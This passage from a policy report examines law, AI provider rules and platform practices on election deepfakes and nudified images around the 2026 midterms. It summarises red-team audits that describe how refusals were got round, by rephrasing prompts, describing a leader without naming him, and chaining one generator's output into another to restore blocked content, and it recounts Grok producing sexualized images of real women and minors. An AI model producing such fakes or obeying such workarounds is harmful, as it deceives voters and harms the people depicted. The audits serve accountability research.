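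The state's position becomes somewhat weaker in 2027, when large platforms have to show users what the record contains. Information that was hidden in a file will then appear as something close to a label next to a political video. The platform could object that the state is compelling its speech, though its argument would be weaker than X's in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

The unique identifier could compromise a user's anonymity. California prohibits the checking tool from revealing personal information in a file unless the person concerned consents. But a provider that keeps records of its users' requests might connect an identifier to an account, perhaps in response to a subpoena. A satirist who feared exposure could rely on *McIntyre*, in which the Supreme Court protected an anonymous pamphleteer. This objection would be much weaker if providers did not keep such records.

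The act has a clear advantage over the election laws that courts have blocked because it applies to pictures of any subject, so it does not single out political speech or favor either side. If a court still applied strict scrutiny, the state would have trouble showing that marks stop much deception, because a forger can easily choose a tool that does not mark its output. A challenger could add that European law already leads the biggest providers to mark their output without an order from California. Under *Zauderer*, a provider would do better to argue that the burden is excessive. That argument became stronger when SB 1000 extended the duty to the smallest providers, though they can reduce their costs by using someone else's checking tool.

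On balance, a duty on providers to add hidden marks has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than any of the laws that make speakers label their own political media. Nobody appears to have challenged the marking duties yet. The largest companies have little to gain from suing, since they would still have to mark their output for Europe. The small providers that SB 1000 added have a stronger complaint but less money to pursue it. xAI may be an exception, because it has not signed the European code and in December 2025 it sued California over another transparency law, which makes AI developers publish information about their training data.

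## What model providers forbid and how well it works

A watermark helps people identify a fake after someone has made it. A model provider can also refuse to make the fake. The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so a provider may refuse requests that a state could not outlaw. The largest providers all forbid media like clips (b), (c) and (d) in their written rules, but researchers who test the tools often get the forbidden material.

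### The written rules

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026. They ban political campaigning, which OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech for a person to deliver, but not to produce robocalls or "deceptive synthetic media". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 17, 2024. xAI's current policy took effect on August 14, 2026 and carries the company name SpaceXSI (2026). Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are undated.

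Meta lets anyone download its open-weight Llama models but attaches an acceptable use policy. The Llama 4 version dates from April 2025. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that Llama's policy prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation".

| Provider | Real people's likeness | Political content | Sexual images | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
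| OpenAI | No use without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | No campaigning, election interference or "demobilization activities" | No "non-consensual intimate content" | Not mentioned |
| Google | No impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | No deceptive claims about "governmental or democratic processes" | No non-consensual intimate images or pornography | Possible exception for "artistic considerations" |
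| xAI (SpaceXSI) | No deceptive impersonation or portrayal in a "false light" | No election rule | No "undressing or nudifying real persons" | Not mentioned |
| Midjourney | No images that could "harass, abuse, defame, or otherwise harm" | No images for campaigns or "to try to influence the outcome of an election" | No nudity or sexualized images | No exception; bars "inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" |
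| Meta (Llama) | No impersonation without consent or legal right | No disinformation | No sexual violence, sexual solicitation or exploitation of children | Not mentioned |

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Midjourney all forbid clip (d), the nudified photograph. They also forbid clip (c), the fake confession, though under different rules. xAI has no election rule, but its bans on defamatory depictions and fabricated evidence both cover the confession.

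The companies differ most on clip (a), the Harris parody. Google's rule allows an imitation if it is disclosed, so Kohls's title would probably be enough. OpenAI's rule should also allow the video if nobody could mistake it for a real advertisement. Midjourney's rules would probably forbid it even with a label, since it attacks a candidate during a campaign. Those rules require no proof of deception, knowledge or harm, so a state law with the same wording would be far broader than AB 2839, the ban that Judge Mendez struck down.

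### How providers enforce the rules

Providers usually combine several safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it examines | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The user's words and any uploaded picture | Whether the user will label the result |
| Model refusal | The request and the conversation around it | Whether the user's stated purpose is true |
| Output classifier | The finished picture, or a video's frames and transcript | Whether the event happened or the person agreed |
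| Consent check | Whether the person shown has authorized the use | Whether an unauthorized imitation is a fair joke |
| Account ban | A user's requests over time | What the user will do with a new account |

OpenAI checked both prompts and outputs in its video app Sora 2, including several frames of each video and a transcript of the speech, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. These checks work fairly well for nudity, which a classifier can detect in the picture, but much less well for deception, which depends on how the user later presents the file.

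Consent checks avoid that problem because they don't depend on what the video means. Sora required people to opt in before others could use their likeness, but this means a politician who never opts in cannot appear in anyone's satire. OpenAI applied the rule differently to the dead. It blocked Martin Luther King's likeness, but Biometric Update reports that OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures.

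Providers ban accounts only after at least one violation. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes both automated detection and human review. Users first receive a notice and can appeal, and repeated violations may lead to account restrictions. Midjourney warns users that a request its filters allow may still break its rules.

An account's history can reveal misuse that a single request does not. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A request for any one of those articles might have looked like ordinary writing help.

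### The Munich accord of 2024

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI election content. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI, TikTok and X. The accord covered convincing fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. The companies promised to assess their models for these risks, try to detect such content, and tell the public about their policies. The accord was voluntary, applied only to the 2024 elections, and set no common test or penalty.

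In March, *Fake Image Factories*, a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), tested 40 prompts on each of four image generators: ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio. Half the prompts were about Biden or Trump and half were about voting. If a tool refused, the researchers rephrased the request, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming him. The tools produced realistic, misleading images in 41% of tests. The rate was 65% for Midjourney, the only one of the four companies that had not signed the accord (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024). All four already prohibited misleading images, according to the BBC's *AI can be easily used to make fake election photos*.

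Some safeguards became stricter before the election. Midjourney blocked all images of Biden and Trump. In a test that Michigan Public (2024) reported in August, ChatGPT refused to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box. In the month before the election, OpenAI rejected over 250,000 requests for images of the major-party candidates (Greene et al., 2025).

The accord's promises covered only 2024, and no joint pledge replaced them for the midterms. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies recommending measures against deceptive election content. Bernard found that by June OpenAI and Anthropic had published election plans and Google had updated its elections page. Meta's statement contained nothing about safeguards for its own AI models, and Microsoft did not appear to have renewed its earlier commitments.

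### Tests in 2025 and 2026

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells AI companies data on false claims, tested Sora 2 two weeks after its release. Two analysts chose 20 false claims that had recently spread online, leaving out six about named officials because OpenAI said it blocked public figures (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). When Sora refused a prompt, the analysts tried up to two other phrasings. Sora produced 16 videos, 11 on the first attempt. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots.

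The block on public figures was more effective, though not perfect. Sora blocked prompts that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but a prompt for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced videos of a man who resembled him. The same prompt no longer worked five days later, and similar descriptions of Trump and Musk failed too.

Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro did worse in December 2025. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, report that it illustrated all 30 false claims on the first attempt. It depicted the public figures in all nine prompts that involved them. It also added convincing details on its own. When asked for a false MSNBC report, it depicted Nicolle Wallace, a real anchor whom the prompt had not named.

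In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three voice tools, ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+, on 20 false claims. They presented each claim as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request for a script presenting the claim as true. ChatGPT and Gemini complied with about half of the script requests, while Alexa+ refused all of them. Amazon pointed to its partnerships with news organizations, but a comparison of three products cannot show whether those partnerships made the difference. The test did not involve imitating anyone's voice, so it does not show how easily someone could make another Biden robocall (clip (b)).

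The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, ran the broadest recent tests between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on them, reports that six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false election claims in text. But every image, video or audio tool he and his colleagues tested produced convincing fakes, including a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

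Some of the refusals were easy to get around. When researchers asked Runway's image generator for a scene of ballot tampering, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. The slower version of ChatGPT kept a label on the fake memo saying it was fictional, but the faster version removed the label when asked.

Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the tests on six image generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* reports real improvement only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

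Six days later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The two results are compatible because the Brennan Center's prompts concerned fraud and voting, while NewsGuard's concerned candidates. OpenAI may have fixed how the generator handles one kind of request and not the other.

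These tests measure how often people who want a fake can get one, not how often people try. The samples are also small. Even if NewsGuard's 20 Sora prompts had been a random sample, a result of 16 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. And a picture that counts as a failure in an audit might be lawful, for example if it illustrates an article about the hoax. But two organizations using different prompts reached much the same conclusion, and neither found that the tools had become stricter overall since 2024.

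### Grok in January 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok has its own account on X, where users could ask it in public to alter a photograph. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* notes that xAI had added a "spicy" mode for adult content to its image and video tool in July 2025. The company's rules at the time, dated January 2, 2025 (xAI (2025)), prohibited sexualizing children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". They did not mention undressing anyone, and a picture of a woman in a bikini is not clearly pornographic.

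In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand surged. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Some showed minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's own policy, Bloomberg Law reported on January 2 in *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

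The widely quoted estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of the total is about 3 million images. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

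The sample was large enough that sampling error in the 3 million figure is only about 1%. The estimate for children is less precise, ranging from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" matters more. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the researchers included people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses, and did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether anyone had consented. So the figure is not a count of nude pictures or of victims, and it could include consensual images such as Musk's picture of himself.

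Conger and her colleagues made a separate, lower estimate for the New York Times. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to find sexual content, then checked some of the results by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women.

xAI responded in stages. X at first put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (TechSpot). On January 8 and 9 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. That greatly reduced the number of images, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) points out that the separate Grok app still generated pictures for free.

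On January 14, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also describes a block on generating such images where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues then found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its app and website still made sexual content in private. As of January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

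By August 2026 xAI's written policy explicitly banned nudifying real people. In its July lawsuit challenging HF 1606, Minnesota's law on nudification tools, xAI argued that it already forbade such misuse (MPR News' *Elon Musk's company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images*). The January episode weakens that argument because it shows that a written rule prevents little misuse if the software does not enforce it.

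### Whether private rules can do what the law cannot

The case for private rules rests on gaps in the law. A state can rarely ban a political deepfake, and a candidate who sues for defamation will usually win only after the election. A provider can prevent clip (c) from being made, even if the person requesting it is anonymous or lives abroad. Ahmed therefore wants companies to treat election content as a sensitive category, apply the same safeguards in every version of a product, and refuse requests outright where a partial refusal is easy to undo.

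The Grok episode supports part of this case. The number of images rose sharply when the feature was free and Musk was promoting it, and fell when X charged for it. Many of the users were evidently casual and did not go elsewhere when the feature became less convenient. Many of the pictures were also outside the scope of the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which does not cover a fake picture of someone in a bikini.

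The harm to satire is harder to see because nobody publishes the jokes that a filter prevented. OpenAI's 250,000 refusals in 2024 must have included some harmless requests, but the number does not show how many. In 2023 Midjourney banned an artist who had made a series of realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives to warn the public about how AI would change blackmail (Futurism). Boucher quotes Midjourney's founder, David Holz, as saying that "political satire in china is pretty not-okay" and that access for Chinese users mattered more than satire. A company may make that choice for purely commercial reasons.

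Google's approach seems better than Midjourney's, because it depends on whether the user means to deceive and allows for artistic work. When Google rewrote the policy, it said that exceptions could also cover journalism. But a rule based on intent is harder for software to apply, which may be one reason Nano Banana Pro refused nothing.

Differences between companies' rules weaken all of them, since a forger needs only one tool that allows the forgery. When Sora blocked a politician's face, Nano Banana Pro would still generate it. Companies can also change their rules at any time. In 2024 ChatGPT's rules prohibited images of political figures, but OpenAI's current policy does not. Gemini's images carried a visible watermark in the spring of 2026 but not in October.

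Rules for open-weight models are even weaker. Llama's policy is a license condition, so Meta could take legal action against someone who violates it, but only if it found out. A person who runs a model on their own computer can remove its filters, and nobody reviews the output or bans the account. *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds* reports that Stability AI, whose image models are also available to download, banned disinformation in March 2024. The company could not control how people used copies already on their computers. Holz warned that same month that determined deepfake makers would use alternatives trained on specific people (PBS).

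Private rules are therefore most useful against careless or impulsive users, who probably cause most of the harm like that in clip (d), and least useful against a well-prepared forger who wants to publish clip (c) two days before an election.

### Officials who press companies for rules

A state cannot directly ban much of this material, and the Supreme Court has limited officials' power to pressure providers into banning it instead. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had pressed them to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. She allegedly told one insurer, Lloyd's, that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade companies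 not to support it, but they may not threaten companies with legal punishment to make them suppress it.

To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned adverse consequences. Senator Warner's letter looks like persuasion, since a single senator cannot fine a company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, however, has the power to sue, and in January 2026 he urged xAI to take "immediate action" while investigating whether Grok's images broke state law, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

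Bonta's demand was probably still lawful, because officials may threaten to enforce a valid law against conduct that seems to violate it. An offer to drop the investigation in return for a rule against satirical images of the governor would be much harder to defend legally.

Users would struggle to prove such pressure in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, without deciding whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started before much of the alleged pressure, so the plaintiffs had to connect particular removals to pressure from particular officials and show that similar removals were likely in the future.

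A satirist whose prompt an image generator rejects would face the same problem. The refusal notice does not mention any official, and the company can say it was protecting its reputation. A provider that resented the pressure could sue more easily, because it would know what the official had said.

### Holding companies to their promises

Consumer protection law gives officials a safer way to hold companies to their own rules. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and states have similar laws. A claim is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had promised disappearing messages although recipients could easily save them. The First Amendment is not much of an obstacle because it does not protect misleading commercial claims.

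A provider's usage policy can forbid something without promising that the software will prevent it, as OpenAI's ban on confusing likenesses does. A company takes a greater risk when it describes its own product. X announced in January that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, a claim that a regulator could test. The announcement made no such promise about the separate app, so the app's output did not contradict it. When NewsGuard asked about Nano Banana Pro's safeguards, Gemini replied that they were intended to prevent it from knowingly generating false information on topics of public interest. A regulator could reasonably ask Google whether it stands by that description.

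Private plaintiffs may be able to use the same idea. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the company behind an anonymous messaging app had said it would unmask and ban users who sent bullying messages, but allegedly never did. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred claims that the app was defectively designed, but not claims that the company had misrepresented what it would do. A person whose photograph someone nudified, as in clip (d), would often have a weaker claim, because they may never have used the generator, whereas the Yolo plaintiffs had used the app and relied on its promise.

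The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. xAI has never made a promise about election deepfakes, so it has none to break, and a provider that drops a safeguard can avoid liability by changing its public description first. A state could respond by requiring providers to publish their rules on election fakes and report how they enforce them. But the Ninth Circuit held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that a similar requirement to report on disputed content was probably unconstitutional.

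## What platforms do by their own choice

A forger who gets past a model provider's filters still has to post the fake somewhere, and platforms, like providers, can restrict material that a state could not. Their written rules are fairly detailed, but in a March 2026 test the best platforms labeled only two-thirds of the AI-generated files they received, and Instagram labeled one in seven.

### What a platform sees and what it lacks

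When someone asks an image generator for a picture of a senator accepting an envelope of cash, the provider sees the request and the finished picture, while the platform where the picture is posted sees the caption, the account's other posts, the comments and the number of views. That context matters for clip (a), the Harris parody, which is easier to mistake for a real advertisement without its title.

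A platform also controls how far a post travels. It can, for example, stop recommending a doubtful video without deleting it. Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026), in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*, point out that the same misleading claim behaves differently in a recommendation-driven video feed than in a private messaging service. They want election teams to examine how a product distributes posts, establishes identity and makes money from attention before deciding what content to prohibit.

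But a platform usually doesn't know how someone made a file. Asking an AI system is little help, since Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots he and his colleagues tested could not identify AI-generated media, even media the chatbots had created. The AI provider can show how the file was made through a watermark or a signed C2PA record, if the platform reads it. Providers also need platforms, because a provider rarely learns that a customer has deceived voters until the file is circulating.

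### The written rules

Meta's current rules are in its *Misinformation* and *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* policies, both as of November 25, 2026. YouTube's main rules are in *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, as of October 23, 2026, and *Elections misinformation policies*, as of March 2026. The table mostly describes older rules for TikTok and X. EU DisinfoLab (2023) found that both companies' policies on misleading media covered synthetic media by late 2023, but either company may have changed the details since.

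| | Meta | YouTube | TikTok (mostly 2023) | X (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users must disclose | Realistic video and audio | Realistic AI content | Realistic synthetic media | No general duty |
| Platform labels unasked | Files with signals such as C2PA data; fakes with a high risk of deceiving the public | Files with C2PA data, from YouTube's own AI tools, or that its software detects | Files with provenance data, since 2024 | Deceptive media likely to cause wide confusion or serious harm |
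| Platform removes | Falsehoods about how to vote or whether a candidate is running | Falsehoods about how to vote; doctored media that may cause "egregious harm" | Fake endorsements by public figures | The same media it may label |
| Political ads | Allowed, with AI disclosure | Allowed, with AI disclosure | Banned since 2019 | Allowed in the US since 2023 |

Meta and YouTube both label far more than they remove. YouTube's example of a doctored video it would remove is one that falsely shows a candidate announcing their withdrawal from the race. Meta would also remove that claim. Neither company lists false accusations against a candidate among the content it would remove.

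In May 2026, YouTube made its labels for realistic AI content easier to see. They now appear directly below the player, or on the video itself for Shorts, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. YouTube also began labeling videos that its software identifies as AI-generated when the creator hasn't disclosed this. A creator who disagrees can usually reverse such a label, but not if the file contains C2PA data showing that AI generated all of it. Stripping out that data therefore gives a forger more control over the label than an honest user has.

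Google announced its disclosure rule for political ads, including those on YouTube, in September 2023, and Meta announced its own that November (Fortune, 2023). Meta rejects ads that break its rule if it notices them. Meta's rule used to cover any realistic media that an advertiser had "digitally created or altered", but it now covers only media made or edited with other companies' generative AI tools, so a campaign no longer has to disclose a fake made with ordinary editing software. Since June 1, 2026, Meta has also checked ads for AI use itself, but it puts the resulting label in a panel behind a three-dot menu, where most viewers will probably never see it.

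Meta also blocks new political ads in the last week of an American campaign, though not ads that have already run or ordinary posts. Meta (2026) says in its midterm plan that there may not be enough time to contest new claims. Justice Brandeis likewise wrote that counter-speech is the remedy for falsehood only if there is time for it, but a state that banned all new political advertising for a week would almost certainly lose in court.

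### What the person shown can request

YouTube gives people the most developed way to find fakes of themselves. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the process. A person submits a government ID and a short selfie video, and YouTube turns the video into a mathematical template of the face. Its software compares each new upload with the template once and lists possible matches for the person to review. It does not search older videos. YouTube opened the tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026 and to all adult creators in May, although it is still unavailable in some countries.

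YouTube's likeness detection tool originally matched only faces. In September, YouTube announced that it would add voices (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). That should help with fakes like the Harris parody, which depends on an imitated voice.

Anyone who finds a fake of themselves on YouTube can ask the company to remove it, even without enrolling in the detection tool, but removal is not guaranteed. YouTube considers whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI and whether the video is realistic, has value as parody or public debate, or shows a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a candidate.

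A complaint can also lead to a "likeness claim", which may block the video completely. In August YouTube announced four grounds on which an uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the video is genuine; or the person does not appear in it (PPC Land, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, 2026). Having labeled the video as AI-generated is not a defense.

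Meta's midterm plan gives candidates less protection. The company removes accounts that people report for impersonating candidates, and it uses facial recognition to catch scam ads that misuse pictures of public figures. Neither measure covers a fake confession by a candidate when the person posting it uses their own name.

### The parody and the fake confession

Clip (a) should stay up on all four platforms. YouTube required Kohls to disclose the imitation, and he did. Meta would also require him to use its disclosure tool, even though his title already includes "PARODY". TikTok's 2023 rule would probably have accepted a clear caption. X's rule allowed satire unless it caused significant confusion about whether the media was genuine.

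That exception fits Kohls's own post better than Musk's copy, which left out the title and which a governor and a senator treated as realistic. X had good reason to at least label Musk's copy. But Musk owns X, and no outside body could make the company apply its rule to him.

If Harris filed a likeness claim on YouTube today, Kohls could dispute it as parody. The announcement of the dispute categories gave no deadline for reviewing disputes, so a satirist who eventually wins might still have a video offline during the last days of a campaign.

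Clip (c), the fake confession, would violate YouTube's disclosure rule, whose listed examples include a public figure admitting to a theft they never admitted to. But the maker will not disclose anything, and YouTube's penalties are for creators who "consistently" fail to disclose. The candidate's best option is a privacy complaint, since the video is realistic, unlabeled and shows a public figure confessing to a crime. YouTube may still give the uploader time to edit or delete it first. A candidate not already enrolled in likeness detection cannot sign up in time, because verification can take five days and the clip appears two days before the election.

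On Facebook or Instagram, the clip qualifies for Meta's high-risk label, but Meta's removal list does not cover it because the clip gives no false information about voting or about who is running. X's 2023 rule covered the clip more clearly than Meta's does, since it is fabricated, deceptive and likely to confuse many people. But X told the court in its Minnesota case that it leaves most corrections to users, so it is hard to tell from the written rules where the clip would stay up longest.

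### Audits of platform labels

In October 2025 the Washington Post generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried C2PA data, and posted it on eight platforms. Its report, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), found that every platform stripped out the data. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. Because the test used only one video, it doesn't show how often each platform removes the data or fails to label synthetic video.

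Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks, and the platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label files made with their own tools.

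Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every OpenAI file. Meta marks its AI images with a different kind of metadata. Instagram recognized some of those images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. YouTube's rate of about 50% therefore reflects that it reads some companies' marks reliably and misses others. Engineers can fix this more easily than they can fix a detector that makes random errors.

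In 2025, the nonprofit AI Forensics looked for AI-generated images in search results instead of uploading its own. About half of the AI-generated posts it found on TikTok had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts. TikTok says it has labeled more than 3 billion videos, according to the marketing company Make Influence, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many AI videos TikTok failed to label.

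Indicator's audits probably overstate how well labels work against deception, because they used tools from large companies, most of which mark their files. If half of all deceptive fakes came from tools that leave no mark, a platform that relied only on marks and labeled half of the marked fakes would label just a quarter of all deceptive fakes. But the audits took place before YouTube introduced automatic detection in May and before the marking duties in California and the EU began in August, so a new audit might find better results. In California, labeling will also stop being entirely voluntary in January 2027, when the duties for large platforms begin.

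### The 2026 midterms

There does not seem to be a public count of how many midterm deepfakes each platform labeled, removed or left up. The available evidence is mostly individual cases and counts that mix AI fakes with other falsehoods.

In August 2026, 18 members of Congress wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about campaign deepfakes. The letter, published by Congressman Kevin Mullin (2026), describes several incidents in the Senate races in Texas and Georgia, including an ad with a lifelike fabricated video of the Texas candidate James Talarico. The lawmakers asked how Meta enforces its rules on AI-generated political posts that are not ads.

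Instagram cited fraudulent activity when it removed the account of "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer whom a medical student in India had invented with AI tools. The account had gained thousands of subscribers by then, according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026). Because Hart was not a deepfake of a real person, nobody could have complained that the account used their likeness.

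NewsGuard tracked false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms. By October 19 it had found 382 appearances of 27 claims, 55% of those appearances on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). The news agency AFP reported NewsGuard's finding that 93.1% of the false claims had no Community Note, but did not explain the calculation. A week later the tracker had recorded 432 appearances of 32 claims. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that NewsGuard does not say all the claims were AI-generated. The figures suggest that user-written notes missed most of the false claims, but they do not show how X handled deepfakes.

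In an earlier case, in late 2025, an unlabeled TikTok video played fake audio of Trump berating his cabinet over documents about Jeffrey Epstein. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) cites NewsGuard's finding that more than 3 million people viewed it within days. The video showed only the White House, so few viewers could have recognized the fake from the picture.

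### Whether to rely on platform rules

The best argument for platform rules is speed, since a platform can label clip (c) within minutes, long before any court could rule on it. The platform can also consider the title and the audience, and it can choose a milder response than deletion. *Moody v. NetChoice* gives it considerable protection from a state that objects to its choices.

But platforms often act only after someone outside the company complains publicly. In February 2026 YouTube banned six channels and stopped four others from earning money after Indicator reported on fake AI-made legal videos. According to TechSpot, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, found this year that Meta's labels depend too much on users disclosing AI and on staff escalating posts for special review. The board asked for a separate rule on AI-generated content and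 more frequent use of the high-risk label.

Companies can also weaken a rule whenever they like. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková) describes how Meta moved manipulated media in July 2024 from the list of misinformation it removes to the list of content it labels. Meta later replaced its American fact-checking program with notes written by users. Twitter belonged to the coalition behind C2PA until Musk bought the company and renamed it X. Voters and candidates had no say in these decisions.

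YouTube lets uploaders dispute likeness claims and correct most automatic labels. But it judges the disputes itself, and it has not said how many succeed or whether a person reviews each one. According to PPC Land, some creators reported in 2025 that other kinds of appeals were rejected within minutes. A satirist who loses a likeness dispute has no constitutional claim against YouTube.

On balance, platforms are better placed than courts to label clip (c) and slow its spread, but it would be unwise to depend on them. Meta could improve its rules considerably by extending the reasoning behind its ad freeze to ordinary posts. In the last week of a campaign, it could stop recommending any realistic, unlabeled video of a candidate confessing to a crime until someone had checked it. That would sometimes delay a genuine recording, which is a serious drawback just before a vote, so the check would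 have to take hours rather than days.
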